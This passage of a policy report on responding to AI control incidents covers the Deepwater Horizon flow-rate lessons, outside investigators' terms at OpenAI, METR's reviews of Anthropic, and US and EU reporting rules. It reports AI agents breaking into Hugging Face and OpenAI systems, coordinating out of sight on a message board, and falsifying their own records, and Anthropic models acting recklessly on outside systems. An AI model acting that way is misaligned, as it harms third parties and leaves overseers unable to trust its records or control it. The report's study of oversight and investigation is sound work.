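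The government had few people who could check BP's plans. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reports that the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most four or five employees overseeing BP's work in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked what the regulator would do if the government took over, two employees said they would hire a major oil company.

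BP asked for help, and in early May it held a meeting of at least 35 people, including competitors, university engineers and all four companies in the world that specialised in controlling wells. The responders had more trouble measuring the problem, as the table shows.

| Date in 2010 | Source of the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | John Amos of SkyTruth, from satellite images | 5,000 to 20,000 |
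| 28 April | Coast Guard, citing government scientists | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer | 26,500 |
| 13 May | Three academics, from a BP video of the larger leak | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group, set up by the government | 12,000 to 25,000, as a lower bound |
| 10 June | The same group | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | The same group, with the energy secretary's team | 35,000 to 60,000 |
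| 2 August | The same teams | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* traces the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day to an unsolicited one-page note from a government scientist. He wanted to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was far too low. He judged the speed of the oil by eye, ignored the second leak and called the result very rough. He said the oil could have been moving twice as fast as he assumed, which would have doubled his figure. The estimate of 5,000 remained official for a month.

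The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* put the final estimate at 4.9 million barrels, give or take about 10%. The later *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) supports a daily flow of 50,000 to 70,000 barrels. In 2015 a federal court put the total at 4 million barrels, which still averages about 46,000 barrels a day, nine times the figure officials had used for most of May.

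### What the low estimates did to the work

The Coast Guard had a better figure on 23 April, three days after the explosion, when an internal report put the worst case at 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. Officials told the commission's staff that they had planned the clean-up for a worst case all along. If so, the low estimates may have done little harm to the clean-up on the surface, though they damaged public trust.

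The low flow estimates probably mattered more to the work under water. On 6 May, BP began lowering a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak to funnel the oil to a ship. Gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush that blocked the dome and made it float. Nobody at BP then believed that the flow exceeded 14,000 barrels a day, and the ship could process only 15,000. Government officials later said the slush had formed so quickly partly because the flow was so large. However, the commission's staff doubted that a better estimate would have changed the decision to try the dome, since BP had nothing else ready and the dome could not make the spill worse.

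The stronger case concerns the "top kill" of 26 to 28 May, when BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down. Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* reports that BP's chief executive gave it as much as a 70% chance of success, while the energy secretary, Steven Chu, was not convinced. According to a 2012 Justice Department criminal complaint, BP engineers had concluded beforehand that the method would probably fail if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. The actual flow was about four times that. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's staff as saying that several government advisers told them the high flow rate was the more likely cause of the failure, because BP pumped the mud too slowly and the oil pushed it back out.

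At the time, BP suspected instead that mud had escaped through damage in the well's lining. If so, closing the well at the top could force oil out through the surrounding rock. BP and the government therefore turned to collecting the oil, and did not shut the well with a new cap until 15 July, 48 days after the top kill. A correct estimate in May would have made BP's explanation less convincing, but nobody can say how many days it would have saved, because engineers also had to prepare the cap and check that closing it was safe.

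### The scientists on the eighteenth floor

On 11 May, Chu telephoned several prominent scientists and asked them to be in Houston for a meeting at 6:30 the next morning. Others joined later, including the geologist Peter Flemings, who was on a family hiking holiday when Chu's assistant rang and asked him to join a web conference within hours, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013). Some of the advisers knew the oil industry and others had to learn the basics first, so they had little influence on BP's strategy in May.

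The structure also held back Chu's advisers and the engineers from three national laboratories, because neither group had a formal role in the unified command. The laboratory engineers worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters, while the regulator and the Coast Guard were on the third. One of the regulator's employees was there for over two months but never dealt with the laboratory team and had no idea what it was doing. BP gave officials information only when they asked, so they had to know what to ask for. The teams had no regular process for making requests until mid-June.

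The scientists were very useful once they could ask for specific data. On 13 June, Chu's team had BP place a pressure sensor above the well, and two days later the top of the official flow estimate reached 60,000 barrels a day. When BP closed the new cap in July, the pressure was lower than expected, which could have meant a leak underground. Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist, worked overnight on a model showing that an intact well could produce the same readings, and officials kept the well shut.

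### Confidentiality between BP and outside scientists

BP released thirty seconds of video on 12 May, and within a day three academics had independently produced estimates of the oil flow that were far closer to the truth than the official one. BP replied that nobody could measure the flow accurately. *The New York Times* reported that BP had also refused to let scientists from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measure it, saying the number was not relevant to the response.

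BP had a strong financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow, because US law based the maximum fine on the number of barrels spilled. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. The video did not help anyone cause another spill. Secrecy of this kind protects a company from legal exposure, and responders should suspect it whenever a company withholds a basic measurement.

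Government officials withheld information too. The White House budget office refused a request to publish worst-case models. The Flow Rate Technical Group recruited one of the academics, Steven Wereley, but published only his team's minimum figures. Some members of the team had calculated maximums above 50,000. The commission's staff thought the estimates might have improved faster if outside experts had seen more of the data.

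Woods Hole finally measured the flow on 31 May. The measurement implied roughly 28,000 to 55,000 barrels of oil a day, but the government released it in cubic metres per second for oil and gas together, and the press apparently overlooked it. Two years later, during the litigation, BP obtained more than 3,000 of the Woods Hole scientists' confidential emails by subpoena. A lab that wants experts to speak frankly should warn them that lawyers may later read their notes.

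The spill is an imperfect comparison for an AI incident, because everyone knew about it and officials could have shared the flow rate at almost no risk. They still failed to make good use of the scientists for weeks, which suggests that admitting experts is not enough if nobody has given them a place in the organisation.

### What AI exercises have found

Several groups have practised for AI emergencies, though their organisers have mostly published impressions rather than measured results. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked participants to play government agencies and foreign powers during a possible loss of control at an AI lab. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

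CISA's first AI exercise brought more than 50 experts together for four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Participants responded to a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. This is useful practice for sharing information, but in a control incident the AI system itself would be the threat. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers call for regular exercises that include companies and nonprofits as well as government, and for a formal way to learn from each incident. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also recommends drills, along with a written policy for responding to defined scenarios and a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents.

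Organisations that meet at a conference still need to know whom to call during an incident. NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 included a panel on who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. The agenda lists a panellist from Hugging Face and, earlier that day, a talk by CrowdStrike's head of incident response. Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, which both took part in the July response, had therefore been at the same event two months earlier, yet OpenAI and Hugging Face still took days to connect what each had seen.

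IR 8621, the workshop report NIST published in November, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities as topics for future work. *AI Incident Management*, NIST's presentation at the workshop, describes plans for one set of guidance on attacks on AI and another on misuse and malfunction. That is a reasonable way to divide the guidance, but a lab shouldn't set up two response teams to match. The July intrusion was both an attack and a malfunction, and each company had half the evidence.

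Responders may also confuse warning people with reporting to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats these as separate activities, and a lab that has alerted its rivals may still have to file a formal report with a government. The liaison officer should keep a list of both warnings and reports.

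### Signs that the structure is failing

A commander can check for trouble at the end of each work period. These are the signs to look for:

- Two groups are repeating the same work without knowing it, or neither can say what the other is doing.
- Outsiders receive only the documents they know how to ask for.
- The plan relies on a number that nobody can trace to a person and a method.
- A supervisor keeps missing meetings, or has more than seven people to look after.
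- A specialist has spent a whole work period without a written task.
- People give different answers when asked who can shut the model down.
- Someone has orders from two leaders, or doesn't know whether to obey an order, as happened to the helicopter pilots in Iran.

The first sign is the hardest for a compartmentalised team to notice because its members are not supposed to discuss their work. The planning chief should therefore compare the task sheets before handing them out, and the independent reviewer should compare them again a few hours later. If two tasks overlap, the chief can merge the groups or have their leaders meet once a day. In Houston, moving the laboratory team down fifteen floors would have helped.

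## Letting outside investigators into the lab

A technical specialist in the planning section works for the incident commander, but an outside investigator has to report on the lab as well as help it, and may reach conclusions the commander dislikes. The lab therefore has to decide how much the investigator may see and how much of that may be published. The investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026 is the best evidence on both decisions, because the investigators described their terms in detail.

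### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed terms with METR on 29 July. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, started work on the premises that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits, the last on 15 and 16 August, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose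 in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the adequacy of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. This excluded the unauthorised messages between agents that had begun in May, and the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

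The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also could not use the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by Wijk and colleagues' estimate, to analyse the data. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. It also limited them to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and left out at least one because they weren't sure enough of its meaning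 to paraphrase it.

### How the findings changed with more data

OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. (The agents had split each file into many entries.) But the full set arrived late on the last day of the visit. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

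Two days later, the investigators sent OpenAI an optional request for much broader data. Assembling the rest would have taken substantially longer, so OpenAI chose to continue with the data already assembled and invited the investigators back to ask questions about it.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI tool search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the tool identified the agent for only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI identified six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

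The transcripts were incomplete because OpenAI had searched only for signs of the intrusion steps it already knew about. This was a sensible way to start tracing a break-in, but it was poorly suited to finding what else had happened. After its own test, OpenAI invited the team back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the tool traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author.

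The new data changed the findings considerably. After the second visit, the investigators had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. With nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read each message and work out the order of events. They also learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. A word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of an agent that organised much of the work, not the phase of a project, as the investigators had thought.

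If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, OpenAI could still have said truthfully that outsiders had investigated the incident. A commander who wants a thorough investigation should expect the first set of data to be inadequate and plan a second visit from the start. The completeness test is also worth copying, and it works whenever an incident leaves two separate records of the same events, such as a lab's transcripts and a victim's server logs.

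The investigators had more data, but their team was too small to make full use of it. They ran twelve AI searches over the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them, including a search for attempts to evade security checks. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

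A model from another developer would have avoided that conflict of interest, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a rival's computers. A lab could instead let investigators run a model with downloadable weights on a machine inside the lab. That model may be less capable, but it could recheck a sample of the conclusions.

### What a redaction statement covers

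OpenAI and the investigators exchanged drafts and comments for more than three weeks. When OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the kind of information that was missing. The redaction summary statement on the report's first page is for anything important that they could not agree how to describe.

METR had already used almost the same wording in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which resulted from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so the lack of model access in the July investigation was unusual.

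A redaction statement covers only what the lab removed from the text. Even if OpenAI had redacted nothing, readers would still have learned little about what happened after 13 July, because the investigators had agreed not to look into it. The statement also does not cover the edits the investigators made to the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that their report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. Investigators could address this by leaving an unedited copy with a third party that both they and the lab trust, so that someone could later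 compare the two versions.

### Scope and independence

The main objection to the investigation's scope is that it excluded the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI. The outside investigators examined what the agents did, but not whether the company should have stopped them sooner or was fixing the right things. OpenAI answered those questions itself, in an account it published on the same day as the investigators' report. The investigators had not seen that account in advance, and checking it was outside their scope.

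In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges was writing about Anthropic's plan to place METR staff inside the company, but the argument applies to any lab. METR has too few people, and the lab can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

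Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot remove a supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but OpenAI could have declined to invite the investigators back.

The argument for accepting such terms is that refusing them in July would probably have meant no outside investigation of the agents' behaviour for months. OpenAI had no obligation to let METR in. State attorneys general could demand documents, but documents obtained through a legal dispute arrive slowly and rarely come with access to researchers willing to explain them. METR had access to nine. The investigators were also there while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and they improved its evidence as well as their own. OpenAI repeated their completeness test, confirmed that most of the activity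 was missing, and collected a better set of transcripts.

The published report also includes details that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, including that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some tampered with their own records. This suggests that the power to redact was not used to hide the main findings. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, though it contains almost no evidence of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

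When access is voluntary, a lab with a lot to hide is the least likely to invite investigators, so the incidents outsiders get to study will tend to come from the more forthcoming companies. Better terms of access can't fix this. The boards that investigate air crashes don't have this problem, because the law gives them access.

### Security firms and nonprofits

CrowdStrike's work on the intrusion overlapped very little with that of METR and Redwood, whose agreement excluded the extent of the security breach. OpenAI therefore did not have to choose between CrowdStrike and the two nonprofits, although critics told CyberScoop that labs should use established response firms instead of small nonprofits.

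A response firm can send dozens of people within a day. They know how to preserve evidence so that a court will accept it, and they have dealt with the police before. They are clearly the better choice for finding out which machines an agent entered and which passwords it took. The usual drawback is that the client pays the firm and decides whether anyone else sees the findings.

For work on the model itself, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. The expertise includes knowing how tests of AI models can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. An independent evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A commercial firm that earns large fees from a lab might not meet the independence requirement, and neither might a nonprofit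 that relies on the lab for free computing.

Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The number of outsiders a lab admits is therefore an incomplete measure of its openness.

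A lab facing both a network intrusion and a misbehaving model should use both kinds of investigator and let them compare timelines, because a model's reasoning may explain an odd entry in a server log. OpenAI's agreement with METR kept the two subjects separate, and the investigators could not independently check when the agents first gained certain powers inside OpenAI's systems.

### METR's work with Anthropic

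In September 2026, Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating the incidents in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees had permission to share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

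In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, before METR's investigation began, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they noticed a set that the first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It might have discovered the gap anyway, but a lab has to check what records it has when it prepares them for outside investigators.

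Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later altered the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from various points. One model kept taking harmful actions even as the signs that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and admits it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't run such experiments on the main model, so they had to infer its motives mostly from its transcripts.

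In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access to its internal tools, company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

METR's first review to appear after that announcement came from an earlier engagement on weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. In it, Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but asked only for small changes.

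The internal version of the report contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Someone who had read only the public version could easily have reached the same conclusion but credited the safeguards. That mistake would matter when planning for the next model, because limited capability offers less protection as models improve.

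On 5 November METR published two further assessments, based on much deeper access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

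In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the difference private access made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, the central estimate was just below two and a higher figure was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it implied that the speedup was further below two than the company believed.

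These cases suggest that labs often redact reports heavily when investigators get deep access, because the investigators see more that the lab wants to protect. Anthropic removed nothing from a review based on a single document, but it removed most of the best evidence from a review based on its internal data. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. Readers learn more from knowing whether the investigators could say that something important was missing, and which of their conclusions depended on it.

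### Investigations led by lawyers

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people in the field and found that when a law firm hires the technical investigators to gain the protection of privilege, this changes what the investigators write down. Lawyers often tell them not to write a full report or recommend security improvements. Lawyers may also restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company's engineers, and share the results with only a few people, often orally.

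Lawyers have a reason for this caution. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report on a huge data breach. A law firm had supervised the work, but the court decided that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuit. The bank had also sent copies to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, which counted against it. A lawyer who reads that decision will conclude that courts are most likely to order the disclosure of reports that are useful and widely shared.

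This approach has serious drawbacks for a lab with a misbehaving model. The engineers who have to prevent a repeat may never see the findings, and outside investigators would have fewer documents to read. Anthropic's permission for staff to share confidential information with METR solves the ordinary problem of trade secrets, but a lab would need separate legal advice before sharing privileged documents.

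A lab can run two inquiries after an incident. Its lawyers could examine liability in private, while the planning chief keeps an ordinary factual timeline that outside investigators can read. After a data breach at the retailer Target, one team investigated for ordinary business reasons while another worked for the company's lawyers, and in 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the second team's material. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the lab's logs may still reach a court.

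An outside investigation can continue despite legal risk. The attorneys general sent OpenAI their warning letter on 3 August, and METR's team was back in the building two days later.

### Choosing the terms

A lab can start by limiting the investigation to a few urgent questions and readily available data, then widen both on a date set in the contract. From the start, it should let investigators describe their terms publicly and say if something important is missing. The lab gives up almost no secrecy by allowing this, and without it the public can't distinguish a thorough investigation from one that saw only what the lab chose to show.

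Both the lab and the investigators need to pay attention to security terms. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by code names, but it had two security incidents in 2026. Investigators who work entirely on the lab's equipment depend on the lab for access to their own notes. At the end of the first visit to OpenAI, the investigators had to wait until the next morning for the company to send their half-written draft to accounts outside the building.

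| Term | Choices | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A fixed list of questions and dates | Quick to agree, and keeps a small team on the urgent problem |
| | Anything the evidence raises, including the lab's own response | Lets investigators follow surprises and judge whether the lab acted well |
| Data | A set the lab selects | Ready within hours and exposes the least |
| | Everything that matches a simple search, plus a completeness test | Can reveal what the lab did not know to look for |
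| Model access | None | Safest while the model may be dangerous or the lab's systems are compromised |
| | Lab staff run the investigators' experiments in isolation | Tests explanations of the model's behaviour without giving outsiders control |
| | Investigators use the model directly on the lab's machines | Faster, and lab staff cannot influence how the experiments run |
| Security | Work on the premises with the lab's devices | Leaves no copies at other organisations |
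| | Remote work with copies of some material | Admits specialists who cannot travel and lets them keep their own notes |
| Pay | No fee, with free use of the lab's models | Avoids the plainest conflict of interest, though only funded groups can afford it |
| | A fee from the lab | Brings in a large team quickly, and is normal for security firms |
| | A fee from an independent fund | Pays for more people without making them depend on the lab, if the fund already exists |
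| Redaction | Anything not already public | Makes a nervous lab more willing to show raw material |
| | Only listed categories, such as unrepaired flaws, passwords and training methods | Stops the lab from removing findings because they are embarrassing |
| Publication | The lab may veto the report | Hard to justify, except for a private review meant only to help the lab |
| | The lab may delay it until a set date | Gives time to repair flaws and warn victims |
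| | The investigators decide when to publish | Gives readers the most reason to trust the result, once the immediate danger has passed |

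## Reporting to governments and working under classification

A lab negotiates terms with the investigators it invites, but a government can require it to report. In December 2026, those requirements still had large gaps. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies mostly decided for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system broke out of its limits.

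### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations. In the first two, someone dies or is injured because a person stole or altered a model's weights, or because the developer lost control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, which requires no injury, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

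California officials said the July intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth situation could plausibly have applied. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which arguably counts as deceiving the developer. But the deception would also have had to show a higher risk of catastrophe, which is much harder to establish.

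New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines incidents much as California's law does but gives labs far less time to report them. New York rewrote the act after the governor signed it, so summaries of the original bill may name the wrong recipient for reports. A lab should keep the current text of each law with its response plan.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that must be reported.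 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Exempt from public-records requests, though the state may pass reports to other officials |
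| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State records law has exemptions for trade secrets and for details that could endanger safety |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information |
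| EU code of practice, for signatories | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office | As under the Act |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | A control incident, depending on severity | None in law, because the practices are voluntary | The US government | No new legal protection |
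| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Any incident in which a model misbehaves | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a system still under construction | None in law |

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. If all these rules had applied and their reporting periods had started that day, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU code's 25 July and California's 4 August. On 1 August the outside investigators still could not draw confident conclusions. A first report therefore has to be short and say what the lab doesn't know. The EU code allows for this with updates every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that.

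GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or routinely require the developer to share the lessons with other companies. GovAI recommends both, and wants the laws to cover near-misses and anything that happens in training, testing or internal use.

The biggest weakness is that most of the deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline while reporting very little. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so even a 24-hour rule would have produced a report seven months after the event. According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models being tested.

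### The visa applications

The incident that moved the federal government to act was far below all the legal thresholds. In late September 2026, President Donald Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that its test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer recounts that the model filed them in May and August. The department said the episode had never compromised its systems.

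Anthropic reported other odd behavior at the same time, including a model that had sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and withheld the names because some of the affected parties had asked it to.

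The task force responded by telling all AI developers to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

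The complaint about delay is understandable, since the State Department learned in October of something that had started in May. But the delay could mean either that the lab kept quiet or that it hadn't noticed the problem, and a threat only helps in the first case. Anthropic had also come forward voluntarily about an incident that did little harm, and the result was a public warning to the whole industry. Another lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look too hard for incidents.

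On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and a vice chair of the task force, got the job of building a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan adds that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The demand for immediate disclosure is therefore political, though a company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill will probably treat it as an order.

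Michael was still discussing the reporting procedure with AI companies in mid-November. Until that procedure exists, it is reasonable to copy Anthropic's approach of telling the White House and every agency whose systems the agent touched. The liaison officer should send a few lines the same day, covering what the agent did, whether it has stopped, who is affected and when the next report will come.

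### The ten federal practices

The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. It lists ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The three reporting practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance is for training and testing, where the summer's incidents happened and the laws are weakest.

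The practices also affect whether a lab has accurate information to report. NIST, NSA and CISA want labs to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses in advance. A lab that has done this can decide in minutes whether an event needs a report, instead of arguing about definitions as the reporting deadline approaches. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also caution against relying solely on AI systems for monitoring, and want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

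A lab should work from the guidance itself rather than summaries of it. The press release announcing the practices (NSA, 2026) defines control incidents less precisely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance also covers incidents that never affect anyone outside the lab. The unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents in May were the important warning, and they might not have counted under the press release's definition but could have under the guidance's.

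The practices have no legal force, and neither does the voluntary accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have made with the White House. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the commitments it lists sets a deadline for reporting an incident.

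In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025), Alejandro Ortega argues for a legal duty modelled on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biology. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model does not threaten the country. It would then notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help change the developer's procedures. No existing US rule gives officials that role. But Ortega's scheme starts at release, so it would not have covered incidents in testing.

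The government also has to decide what the reports are for. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to public purposes. An early warning must be fast and needs only a few facts, an investigation needs detail, and a prosecution needs evidence that will survive a court challenge. If Michael's system tries to collect all of this on the first day, labs will involve their lawyers and the warnings will be late.

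### Protection for companies that report

The administration's position on liability changed during the autumn. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). By mid-October, the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

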